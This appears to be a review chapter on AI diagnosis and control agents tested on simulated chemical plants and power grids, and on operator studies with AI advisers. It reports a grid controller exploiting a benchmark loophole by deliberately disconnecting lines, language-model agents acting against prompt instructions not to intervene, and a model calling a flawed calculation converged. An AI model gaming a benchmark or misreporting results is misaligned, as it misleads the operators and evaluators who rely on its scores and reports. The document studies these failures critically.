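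The classifier and the language models made different mistakes, so always choosing the correct diagnosis when either had it would have been right in 92.76% of cases. The language models mostly failed by not accepting correct diagnoses from the classifier. In 295 cases the classifier was right and the language model was initially wrong, and the model kept a wrong answer in 140 of them. Telling the models to weigh both sources carefully did not help. Kim ran the main test with the models set to reason only briefly. In a follow-up with four of them, more reasoning improved their own diagnoses by 5.2 percentage points, but it was unclear whether the combined diagnoses improved.

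Kim chose a classifier that made enough errors to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gap would differ with a different classifier. The result still supports PRO-AID's design, in which the language model explains a diagnosis but cannot change it.

### Faults the software has never met

An ordinary classifier has to choose among the faults it was trained on. It gives each one a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. If it was trained only on leaks, bad meters and sticking valves, and a pump seal fails, it may give a leak a 90% probability because a leak is the closest match. The 90% compares a leak with the other two faults and doesn't indicate whether any of the three fits.

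Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, measured how often software mistakes a new fault for a familiar condition. They trained software on normal operation and 12 Tennessee Eastman faults, then tested it with a fault they had left out of the training. On average, each of six existing methods for recognising unfamiliar data accepted the new fault as familiar more than half the time.

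Their own method did so only 1.28% of the time, and it wrongly rejected 1.12% of familiar cases. The method groups the training examples of each fault into clusters, one for each way of running the plant, and measures how far the examples lie from the centre of their cluster. It gives a new case the label of the best-matching fault only if the case is about as close to a centre as the training examples were. Otherwise, it reports an unknown fault.

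This is good evidence that software can learn to answer "unknown", but the test was easier than working in a real plant would be. Li and colleagues held back only three faults from training, one at a time, and left faults 3, 9 and 15 out of the experiment. One of the three, the loss of a feed, was so distinctive that the existing methods were at least 91% accurate overall when it was the unknown. When the unknown was fault 20, whose cause is undisclosed, some methods' accuracy fell to about 54%. The software had also been trained on every operating mode of the plant.

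They repeated the test on a small, real temperature-control rig, with one blockage as the known fault and another as the unknown fault. Their method was 99.69% accurate, but one of the existing methods reached 99.46%, so the test was too easy to show whether either method was better.

### Other operating conditions

When a plant changes its output or its product, its normal readings change too. Suppose a reactor runs at 100°C for one product and 120°C for another, give or take two degrees. A detector trained only on the cooler product raises a false alarm whenever the plant switches to the hotter one. If it is trained on both as a single range, it accepts anything from 98°C to 122°C and misses a fault that heats the cooler product to 110°C. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls this a "blind spot" and proposes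 a detector that accounts for which product the plant is making.

Diagnosis also suffers when the operating mode changes. An extended version of the Tennessee Eastman simulation has 28 faults and six operating modes that differ in product mix and production rate. In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), a classifier that had not been adapted to the mode it was tested in averaged 79% accuracy, ranging from 67% in the worst mode to 89% in the best. One adaptation method raised the average to 85% but lowered the score in the best mode. These tests used more faults and fewer variables than the one with a score of 98.76%, so the change of mode doesn't explain the whole difference. But accuracy that varies by more than 20 points between modes would be a problem for an operator, who would need to know in which modes to distrust the classifier.

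### Real plant data

Detection scores on Tennessee Eastman are so high that they reveal little. Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, compared 27 neural-network methods using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarmed samples that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty samples that raise an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

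All the methods scored above 0.90, including a network that the researchers had deliberately left untrained, which scored 0.933. Seven trained methods had the same score to four decimal places, which suggests that they signalled a fault almost all the time.

A permanent alarm gets a high F1 score on a standard test run because the fault is present for 800 of the 960 samples. Its precision is 83% and its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.91. The best method in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) scored 0.896 on runs of this design. That method is far more useful because it stays mostly quiet when nothing is wrong, but the F1 score doesn't reflect this.

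Researchers have recently begun to publish data from real processes. Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025), in *NoBOOM*, released the first such collection for chemical plants, with recordings from laboratory and pilot plants and from a working process at BASF. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, ran 30 detectors on data from a pilot distillation plant with 34 sensors and actuators. Their average F1 score was 0.532, compared with 0.859 on Tennessee Eastman. The highest score on any of the three pilot-plant datasets was 0.718.

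Some of that drop comes from how the score is calculated. Faults were present in only 25% to 41% of the pilot-plant test data, so under the standard F1 formula a permanent alarm would average about 0.50 there instead of 0.91. The comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues used a variant of F1 that penalises one long alarm for covering several faults, but it suggests that the average detector was not much better than a permanent alarm on the real data.

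They give three reasons why real faults are harder to detect. Sensor noise in the pilot plant was 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulation. Many faults, such as a pipe slowly clogging, developed gradually and at first looked like normal variation. The controllers also partly masked the faults, as the level controller does in the leaking tank. Neural networks beat the simpler statistical methods, with a best average of 0.624 against 0.562, but no method was best on all three datasets.

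Better simulation can supply only part of what is missing. Werner and colleagues fitted a simulator to a single run of a small laboratory distillation plant, then used it to simulate 115 experiments from the plant. It predicted most of the other runs well, but the simulated set includes only 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies in the real data. The simulator could not reproduce foaming or a drifting sensor, for example.

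### What diagnostic software has to provide

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) identifies the same obstacles for nuclear plants. Diagnostic AI may behave unpredictably in situations missing from its training data, faulty instruments can mislead it, and it may do worse on a real plant than on the simulator it was trained on. Cho and Lee designed a display to account for these weaknesses, but they have not reported how well operators diagnose faults with it. Their design and the test results point to four requirements.

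The software has to check its sensors. It should include faulty sensors among the possible faults, as PRO-AID does, and show the operator which readings may be wrong. It also needs a record of what each signal measures, so that it doesn't treat a command to a valve as the valve's position.

Diagnostic software has to be able to report a fault as unknown, preferably with some detail, such as which balance has failed and where. If two known faults fit equally well, the software should name both, along with the reading or test that would distinguish them.

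Its confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Benchmark data make this difficult, because they usually contain equal numbers of each fault and real plants don't. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of leaks and bad meters is 80% confident of a leak, so it considers the evidence four times as likely under a leak. If bad meters are nine times as common as leaks in the actual plant, the odds are 4 to 9, and the chance of a leak is

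4 ÷ (4 + 9) ≈ 31%

An operator might still treat it as a leak, because ignoring a real one could be disastrous. But checking the meter while preparing to shut down makes sense at 31%, though it may not at 80%.

Finally, the software has to give its answer early enough for the operator to act. If a vessel will overflow in 30 minutes, the operator needs five minutes to check and respond, and the process takes 15 to react, then the software has ten minutes, including any persistence test. The usual scores don't measure whether the answer arrives in time. The graph network that Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested gave one answer every 75 minutes because it moved forward 25 samples at a time, although it could run more often in a plant. Distillation faults develop over 10 to 60 minutes, so Hartung and colleagues expect any detector to trade reliability against delay. Cho and Lee's display shows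 the estimated time left before the reactor shuts down automatically, which helps the operator decide whether to wait for a more certain diagnosis.

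## AI agents and language models tested on simulated plants and grids

Diagnostic software leaves the choice of action to an operator. Researchers have also built AI agents, programs that repeatedly observe a system and choose an action. Letting an untrained agent practise on a live grid or plant would be too dangerous, so researchers train and test agents in simulators. Agents can now keep simulated grids running for weeks and steady a simulated chemical plant after serious disturbances. But simple rules often do nearly as well, and some of the agents' success depends on quirks of the simulators.

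### Learning to Run a Power Network

In 2019 the French grid company RTE started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). RTE wanted to draw reinforcement learning researchers to work on running a grid, according to the white paper *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020). In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. The 2019 grid had only 20 lines and five generators. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the largest grid in the 2020 competition had 118 nodes and that more than 300 people took part.

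An agent runs the grid for a simulated week in five-minute steps. At each step it receives the complete state of the grid, including the flow on every line and the production and consumption at every node. It can change the output of power stations, which costs money, or change how lines connect at a substation, which costs almost nothing.

Suppose two power stations producing 100 and 40 megawatts feed the same substation, and two similar lines run from there to a city. Each line carries 70 megawatts, but one has a limit of 60. If the agent splits the substation so that the smaller station alone feeds the weaker line, that line carries 40 megawatts and the other carries 100. Provided the stronger line can carry that much, this removes the overload without changing either station's output.

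A substation with ten connections offers 512 ways of dividing them between two halves, and the 2020 competition allowed more than 70,000 switching actions. Lines that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected automatically, and the run ended when any customer lost power. On one track, an opponent program also disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. On the other, the share of renewable energy in the test differed from the shares in the training data.

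An agent scores −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as the grid would with no action, and 80 for completing the week. It can earn up to 20 more points by cutting operating costs. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, averaging 59 points with the opponent and 51 with unfamiliar shares of renewables. None of the agents earned the points for lower costs. Nine of the 24 test weeks with the opponent remained unfinished, almost all in winter, when demand is high.

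### What the winning agents combined

The ten best entries on each track worked in broadly the same way:

1. If no line is close to its limit, do nothing or return to the normal layout.
2. Otherwise, consider a shortlist of at most 1,000 switching actions, which the team has drawn up beforehand.
3. Rank the shortlist, usually with a trained neural network.
4. Simulate the most promising actions and take the one with the best result.

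Programs could do well in the competition without learning. The runner-up on the renewables track had no trained network. It simulated actions from an ordered list of 200 and scored 49, two points behind Baidu. On the track with the opponent, a similar program came fifth with 41 points, well behind Baidu's 59, so learning probably helped more there. Marot and colleagues noted that even the teams that used learning checked their networks' choices in a simulation before acting.

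Agents have since almost mastered the small grid from 2019. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through sequences of moves. Their agent survived 98.4% of a 28-day run on average, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. It learned fastest when it received only the line loads and a simple reward for surviving. Adding voltages and other readings slowed learning, though an agent without voltage readings cannot detect a voltage problem.

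A recent entry on the 118-node grid used no learned decision rule. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) used standard approximations of power flow to find promising actions, simulated each one ten minutes ahead, and chose the best. Their controller completed 189 of 208 test weeks and made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.8 seconds, well within the five-minute steps. Earlier versions included learned components, but none brought a measurable improvement.

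### A loophole in the opponent

Some of that controller's success came from a rule of the benchmark. In each of three regions, the opponent chooses lines to attack from a list, and it cancels an attack if any line on that list is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore programmed the controller to disconnect one listed line in each region and leave it disconnected.

The opponent plans an attack about every 32 hours in each region, or nearly 16 a week in total. In 764 practice weeks, the controller faced only 62 attacks. When the team turned off the deliberate disconnections, the number rose to 2,378, or about three a week. The controller then completed 679 weeks instead of 706. The attack rate was still far below the planned rate, partly because the controller continued to delay reconnecting lines that were already out. The full benefit of the loophole may therefore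 be larger than the 27-week difference.

Lightning and overgrown trees do not follow such a rule. A real grid missing three lines would usually be less able to survive the next loss. The benchmark also penalises reconnecting lines, which is normally good practice. A program that only reconnected lines completed 92 weeks, while one that did nothing completed 152, because every reconnection exposed a region to attack again. The team described this loophole and measured its effect, which makes the result easier to interpret than most competition scores. An agent that learns by trial and error could find a similar loophole without anyone noticing.

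### Language models that call a simulator

Unlike L2RPN agents, which choose from a list of switching and power-station actions, language models can read procedures and answer questions. Several American research groups have connected them to grid software. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the US national laboratory NREL, now called NLR. The system is meant to read the operating procedures, suggest actions, simulate them on a digital twin (a computer model of the grid that follows its current state) and recommend one to an operator, who makes the final decision.

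The test in that 2024 paper was much narrower than the plan. Control rooms and planning departments often have different names for the same equipment, and a small language model, Mistral 7B, matched up the names. A simulation using the matched names closely reproduced one from the control room's own model. Matching names is useful clerical work, but the test doesn't show how good eGridGPT's advice is.

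A later part of the project, SEA-IT, applies a language model to alarms. Choi (2026) showed its dashboard in June 2026 in *Control Room of the Future* but gave no accuracy figures. The system runs on the grid company's own computers because American grid companies are reluctant to send operating data to a cloud service. Texas A&M University also has a language-model project for grids, AROMA-GPT.

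GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, has more published results. Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025), in *GridMind*, gave language models two kinds of tool. One finds the cheapest generator outputs that respect the grid's limits, and the other performs contingency analysis. A request goes through five steps:

1. The user types a question, such as what happens if the load at node 10 rises to 50 megawatts.
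2. The language model chooses a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The tool, an ordinary power-flow program, calculates the answer.
4. Further software checks the result, for example whether the calculation converged.
5. The language model explains the result in words.

Language models are known to sometimes produce plausible numbers without calculating them. To address this, GridMind is designed to take every number from a stored tool result, so an engineer can trace it. In the 2025 test, all six OpenAI and Anthropic models solved the generator problem on a 118-node grid every time.

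### Right calculation, wrong question

A language model that uses a reliable simulator can still give a wrong answer if it sets up the wrong problem. For example, suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts. Each carries 45 at noon and is forecast to carry 55 at three o'clock. A maintenance planner asks whether one line can be taken out of service that afternoon. If the language model removes the line from the noon grid, the simulator correctly calculates that the other would carry 90 megawatts, and the model answers yes. But at three o'clock the remaining line would have to carry 110 megawatts, which is over its limit.

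Shamseldein (2026) measured part of this problem in *Grid-Mind*, a separate system with a similar name. Grid-Mind assesses whether a new power station or large customer can connect to the grid. In a February 2026 test, the language model DeepSeek-V3 correctly extracted the details of all 50 requests but chose the right tool for only 84% of them.

Newer models can do better. In *AgentiGrid* (November 2026), four models issued the correct simulation commands in all 120 sessions, but the sessions repeated the same fairly simple task many times. Even if the sessions were independent, an error rate of 2.5% would produce a perfect record about one time in 20.

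The language model can also mishandle the result. Jin and colleagues asked six models for the five most critical lines on the 118-node grid. Five models chose the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini replaced one of those lines and reported 165%. The experiment had no reference answer, so it is unclear whether the other models missed the worst case or GPT-5 Mini set up the analysis differently or misreported it. An ordinary program could find the correct answer by removing each of the grid's 186 lines and transformers in turn and sorting the results.

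A log from the same project shows why the checks in step 4 matter. GridMind reported a total load of 4,242 megawatts but only 3,868 megawatts of generation. Generation has to cover both load and losses, so at least 374 megawatts were unaccounted for. The language model flagged the mismatch and suggested reasons for it, but still described the calculation as converged and free of violations. It also reported that the busiest line was at 4% of its limit. Losing a single line could hardly push such a lightly loaded grid to 137%, so the two analyses probably used different loads or limits.

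An Argonne National Laboratory article about *GridMind* quotes one of the developers as saying that trusted tools verify all results before the user receives them. Those tools can check that a solution satisfies the given equations, but not that the equations describe the user's question or that 4,242 megawatts was the right load.

Some language models also reject correct results from a tool. In Kim's test on the Tennessee Eastman plant, language models did worse than the classifier advising them, and they differed widely in how they responded to its advice. When Claude Sonnet 5 was initially wrong and the classifier was right, Sonnet accepted the correction 97% of the time. But when Sonnet was right and the classifier was wrong, it kept its own answer only 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all its correct answers and accepted no corrections. Reminding the models of their own first diagnosis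 made them less likely to change it, and combined accuracy fell from about 76% to 72%.

A classifier can be wrong, which is some reason for a language model not to rely fully on its output. A power-flow program is much more dependable if its inputs are right. Showing those inputs next to the answer is probably the best protection, because an operator can then notice if the program used the noon load for a question about another hour. For standard questions, ordinary software can run the analysis on a schedule without a language model, as it already does for contingency analysis.

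### Restoring a distribution grid

Restoring power after a fault tests whether a language model can choose actions in addition to requesting calculations. In *FLARE*, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026) simulated faults on local distribution grids. In each case, the protection system has isolated the faulty section, leaving some healthy sections beyond it without power. The agent can close a switch to supply them from a neighbouring circuit, but this may overload that circuit.

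Unlike most simulators, FLARE gives the agent incomplete evidence. Sensors cover only some of the grid, fault indicators can be wrong, and customer calls can be missing or misleading. The agent can send a crew to inspect a location, but this takes 45 simulated minutes and the crew may report the wrong result.

The score, called regret, compares the cost of the agent's decisions with two alternatives:

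regret = (agent's cost − cost of best known plan) ÷ (cost of doing nothing − cost of best known plan)

Cost here means the electricity that customers go without, weighted more heavily for businesses and industry. If doing nothing costs 1,000 units, the best plan costs 200 and the agent's plan costs 280, regret is (280 − 200) ÷ (1,000 − 200), or 0.1. A regret of 1 means the agent did no better than doing nothing.

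Subrahmanyam and Choudhary tested five small open models released in 2024 and early 2025. Average regret ranged from 0.08 to 0.15, and every model matched the best known plan in at least half its attempts. In the worst 5% of attempts, however, regret was at least 0.81 for the best model and reached 1 for two others. A grid company would care most about these cases, which the average doesn't show.

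Poor evidence affected some models more than others. When the worst set of reports replaced complete, correct ones, average regret rose from 0.065 to 0.158 for Llama 3.1-8B, but only from 0.060 to 0.089 for Qwen 2.5-7B. When reports were noisy, a simple rule-based method had a regret of 0.060, compared with 0.089 for the best of the five models. Larger, more recent models might well do better.

Separate software checked each switching action before it took effect. It blocked 15,706 actions across the whole study, and 96.4% of them would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. In the main test, the models proposed roughly one unsafe action in every five or six attempts. No unsafe action got through, but the checking software used the true state of the simulated grid, which the agent could not see. In a real control room, the check would have to rely on the same incomplete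 readings as the agent.

### Supervising a simulated chemical plant

The most detailed test on a plant, *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026), used more capable language models. It put them in charge of the Tennessee Eastman plant for 48 simulated hours at a time. The model received a summary of the plant after a new alarm and at least every two hours. It could change nine setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops, start an approved procedure, shut the plant down or do nothing, but it could not move a valve directly. Before each action took effect, other software simulated the next six hours and rejected the action if it would cause a shutdown.

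Each run started with only the basic controllers active. The loops that correct the chemical mix or cut production at high pressure were off, as sometimes happens in real plants when an instrument is out of service. Alhazmi compared the language models with the full set of conventional controls and with a script of nine general rules.

| In charge of the plant | Trips in 39 runs | Unneeded interventions (of 15 runs) | Correct final diagnosis | Average product (m³) |
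|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controllers only | 15 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine-rule script | 0 | 4 | 8% | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, more reasoning | 0 | 9 | 67% | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, less reasoning | 1 | 7 | 69% | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 |

The language models prevented nearly all the trips, but so did the script, which almost never identified the cause. In a further set of simulated upsets, switching on the pressure-protection loops at the first opportunity kept the plant running in all five kinds of disturbance. Avoiding a trip in this simulator therefore requires little diagnosis. The models' advantage was that they often identified the cause, which an operator would need to know to repair the plant. But Claude Sonnet 5 with more reasoning was right at its first attempt in only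 26% of runs, and it sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis later.

All the models intervened too often. In 15 of the runs, the basic controllers would have handled the disturbance without help. The prompt told the models not to act in such cases, and they received a forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. They still acted in 40 of 60 such runs, usually without serious harm.

One of those interventions caused a trip when GLM-5.2 took five actions in response to a random change in the feed and drained the vessel that strips leftover chemicals from the product. In another run, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the fault correctly, but half an hour later it switched to a wrong diagnosis of feed loss and overfilled the same vessel in response. Claude Sonnet 5 with less reasoning misdiagnosed a change in the feed as a sticking valve and adjusted several tank levels before the chemical mix, which it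 corrected too late.

The software that checked actions could not prevent these trips because it simulated each action separately. An action can be safe for six hours and still contribute to a vessel overfilling ten or twenty hours later, after several more actions. A better check would simulate the whole sequence and stop the agent when the plant no longer behaves as predicted.

The way the summary presented the readings also affected the results. At first it listed the desired and measured product compositions separately, and Claude Sonnet 5 did not respond to a gap of 13.6 percentage points between them. When Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the model corrected it in every run. A benchmark score therefore depends on the engineer who writes the summary as well as on the language model.

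Designers can restrict a language model further by using written procedures. *NuHF Claw* (2026) describes an assistant, built around a plant simulator, for the digital control room of a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. The assistant records how operators carry out procedures on the screens and links each written step to a fixed sequence of screen actions. This makes it harder for the language model to invent a step, but it doesn't help if the crew has chosen the wrong procedure, as happened at Three Mile Island.

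### What the simulators leave out

L2RPN agents receive the complete, correct state of the grid every five minutes. Their scores are therefore no evidence that they would notice a failure like the one in Ohio in 2003, when operators lacked this information because their alarms had stopped working.

The plant test left out faulty sensors and stuck valves of the kind that misled the crews at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven. It also gave the language model and the checking software a simulator that started from the exact state of the plant and included the disturbance in progress. Alhazmi chose this setup so that bad predictions could not explain the models' mistakes. In a small trial with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he used a simulator that did not include the disturbance, and the share of time that the model ran the plant without handing over to an operator fell from 100% to about 85%.

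Using the same simulator to choose and check an action creates another weakness. If the simulator models a closed valve as open, the agent may propose an action that depends on the valve being open, and the action will pass the check. A separate check, such as a mass balance calculated from live readings, could catch that mistake.

FLARE shows that researchers can simulate bad evidence, but it simplifies the problem considerably. Its "stale" sensor readings are labelled as up to 45 minutes old, although the values are current. An agent that ignored the label would do no worse in the simulation, but in a real control room it might reconnect a line that had failed half an hour earlier.

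Grid operators also do much of their work by telephone and radio. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, found that operators often depend on staff at other companies to complete a task and have to handle several tasks with different deadlines at once. In L2RPN, by contrast, one agent controls the whole grid and never has to deal with a confusing phone report or a refused request.

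Most of these tests also leave out field crews, who were essential to the recovery at Davis-Besse. Neither L2RPN nor the plant test lets an agent send someone to look at the equipment.

A simulator also contains only the events its designers included. L2RPN's five-minute steps suit slow overloads, but the final cascade in Spain and Portugal lasted less than half a minute. Software that calculates one steady flow pattern per step cannot reproduce the oscillations that preceded that cascade. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with major grid companies, calls more realistic simulators necessary before anyone uses such agents on a real grid. Recordings of real disturbances would help, but confidentiality agreements keep most of this data inside the companies, and Choi lists the lack of data among the main obstacles.

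## Simulator experiments with human operators

In most control rooms, an operator would read the software's advice, decide whether to believe it, and act. Tests in which an AI agent runs the simulator leave out the operator, but other researchers put people in simulated control rooms and measure how well they perform with and without the software's help. Many participants are students because professional crews are scarce. Few of the experiments test what happens when the advice is wrong.

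### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Ninety-two volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, took the part of the operator. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and gave each group one more kind of support than the last:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI adviser |
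|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | On paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | On paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

Every volunteer faced the same three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen normally replaces the methanol that the pump draws out, so the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand to keep the pressure up. In the second, the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime. If the pressure falls too far, air gets into the tank and forms a flammable mixture, and the tank can eventually collapse.

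The third fault comes with an alarm flood. The cooling water in the heat recovery section fails, and nobody can repair it from the control room. The operator has to call a supervisor, who sends a field operator. The researchers assumed the repair would take until the 18th minute. Until then, the control room operator has to keep adjusting the cooling to stop the reactor from overheating.

### How the adviser works

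Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe the adviser, which combines an influence diagram with reinforcement learning. The influence diagram is a network of linked quantities, such as nitrogen flow, pump power and tank pressure. The links carry probabilities, most of which the researchers derived from physical equations. The diagram also includes the operator's options and the costs of bad outcomes. The adviser works in five steps:

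1. It looks for readings that contradict each other. When the pressure controller is on automatic, nitrogen should flow at about 4 cubic metres an hour. If the flow is much lower, the program looks for a fault that would explain it.
2. It predicts the effects of each possible action over the next ten minutes and picks the action with the best expected result.
3. The diagram works with ranges, so it might recommend a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7. A reinforcement learning agent trained for that fault then proposes an exact value, such as 5.6.
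4. If the exact value is outside the range, the operator sees only the range.
5. A panel displays the probable cause, the likely consequences and a shortened procedure.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) call the fourth step a safety barrier because people cannot easily inspect how the learned agent arrives at a value.

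The second step weighs how likely an outcome is against how much it would cost:

expected cost = cost of the action + sum of (probability of each bad outcome × its cost)

Suppose the nitrogen supply has failed, and running the pump at full power has a 2% chance of wrecking a tank worth $1 million. Slowing the pump cuts the chance to 0.1% but loses $3,000 of production. The expected cost is $20,000 at full power and $3,000 + $1,000 = $4,000 at the lower speed, so the adviser recommends slowing down.

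The adviser can also use the result of an action to revise its diagnosis. When the nitrogen supply fails, it first diagnoses a fault in the automatic controller, since that would also explain the low flow. If the flow is still low ten seconds after its first advice, it diagnoses a supply failure and recommends the backup.

The researchers built the adviser for these three faults. They decided it was not feasible to model the whole plant for the third fault, so they made a smaller model for that fault alone. The experiment therefore tests advice only about faults the designers had foreseen, which is the easiest case for such software.

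### Quicker recovery, but no fewer errors

The analysis covered 87 of the volunteers. The table compares the group that had the AI adviser with the group that had everything except the adviser. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the adviser had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fails, with alarm flood |
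|---|---|---|---|
| Time to switch to manual control | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.153) |
| Time to clear the low-pressure alarm | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Does not apply |
| Number of alarms set off | Fewer (p < 0.001) | Fewer (p = 0.008) | No significant difference (p = 0.386) |
| Errors | No significant difference (p = 1) | No significant difference (p = 1) | No significant difference (p = 0.176) |

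An error here means failing to restore the pressure or avoid a shutdown in the first two scenarios, and letting the reactor overheat in the third. The adviser helped people handle the simpler faults faster but did not significantly change how many succeeded. Nearly everyone succeeded with the first fault anyway. With the second, the advised group also set the pump more accurately (p = 0.001), and consequences such as air entering the tank were less serious for them (p = 0.004).

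Prioritised alarms, by contrast, made little difference to the simpler faults, but in the alarm flood the group that had them made fewer errors than the group with no support (p = 0.034). That group also kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002), although it set the cooling less accurately (p = 0.008). Moving the procedures from paper to screen had no significant effect on errors in any scenario.

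Amazu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate each group's chance of success:

| Fault | No support | Prioritised alarms | Plus on-screen procedures | Plus AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Nitrogen supply | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Cooling, with alarm flood | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |

The last row is only weak evidence that screens and AI advice do harm in an alarm flood. The researchers tested each group only against the next one, and neither drop after the second group's 52% was significant. Their second model puts the four groups at 31%, 38%, 43% and 45%, with the AI group highest. That ranking is not good evidence that the adviser helps, because the model treats the group number as a quantity with a single effect and so has difficulty representing a peak at the second group.

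The adviser may have helped less in the flood because nobody could repair the fault from the control room. Abbas and colleagues also show that their learned agent kept raising and lowering the cooling setting. A person following that advice would have to keep entering new values while alarms arrived. Software that set the cooling directly would avoid this, but then nobody would check each change.

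### Students, small groups and 96 tests

Amazu and colleagues' tables contain 96 significance tests. If no form of support had any effect, about five would be significant by chance:

96 × 0.05 ≈ 4.8

Twenty-five results were statistically significant, so some of the effects are almost certainly real. A stricter test divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0005. Eight results pass, all of them comparisons between the AI group and the group before it on the two simpler faults. The gain in speed is therefore well supported, at least for people like these volunteers.

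The effect of prioritised alarms on errors (p = 0.034) doesn't meet the strict threshold. The model's estimates correspond to roughly five successes among 22 people without support and 12 among 23 with prioritised alarms, so one more success in the unsupported group could lift the p-value above 0.05. The threshold is harsh when many of the measures overlap, and filtering alarms plausibly helps during an alarm flood. But another experiment should confirm the effect before a plant relies on it.

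Small groups also make it easy to miss a real effect. Suppose the AI adviser raised the success rate in the flood from 36% to 66%. An experiment with 21 people in each group would find a significant difference only about half the time. The lack of a significant effect on errors is therefore weak evidence that the adviser doesn't help.

Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 test by Hsieh and colleagues of software that helps nuclear operators pick the right procedure for an abnormal event. The software cut both errors and decision time by 25% among the participants, who were 32 graduate students. It is hard to predict how professional operators would differ. They know their procedures and their plant, so they may gain less speed from advice than students do. They may also be better at noticing when the advice doesn't fit.

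### Awareness and workload

Situation awareness matters as well as speed, because an operator may need to take over if the adviser stops working. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared situation awareness in 23 people without the adviser and 25 with it. After each scenario, participants rated their own awareness on a questionnaire called SART. During the scenario, they also answered questions about what the plant was doing and what would happen next, a method called SPAM.

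The self-ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with the adviser scored significantly lower on the questions asked during the scenario. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people with the adviser relied on it too much, while those who worked through the full procedure understood the fault better. The researchers recommend using the adviser mainly when there is no time for the full procedure.

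The questions probably measure awareness better than self-reports do, because people cannot report what they don't know they have missed. The evidence is mixed, however. Abbas and colleagues analysed 47 participants on the same simulator, probably many of the same people. They state in their summary that the adviser increased awareness, but warn in their introduction that it may reduce awareness. The drop in awareness is plausible and fits the out-of-the-loop theory, but it needs an independent test.

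The evidence on workload is no stronger. Participants rated their mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Only frustration was significantly lower with the adviser, and the overall score did not differ. Heart rates were slightly lower, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.09 depending on the test. These results mainly suggest that the adviser made the work less frustrating, although Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that it reduces workload.

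Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict from the control system's logs which participants would fail. Their best model was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 72% for always predicting success. Software like this could in principle detect that an operator is struggling and call for help, but the best predictor was the total number of alarms in the scenario, which is known only once it ends. A model that also used the questionnaires relied heavily on participants' ratings of their own awareness, which they gave after seeing how the scenario had turned out.

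### Professional crews and the lumberjack model

Some of the most realistic experiments take place in Halden, Norway, where the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) has simulators that reproduce entire nuclear control rooms. Much of the work there concerns the lumberjack model, named after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. According to the model, more automation improves performance while everything works, but worsens awareness and performance when the automation fails.

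*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* ranks software that recommends a response as more automated than software that only identifies the problem. The model therefore predicts that losing an AI adviser would hurt operators' performance more than losing a good alarm system would.

A 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues of earlier experiments supported the model. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four nuclear simulator studies for the same pattern and mostly didn't find it.

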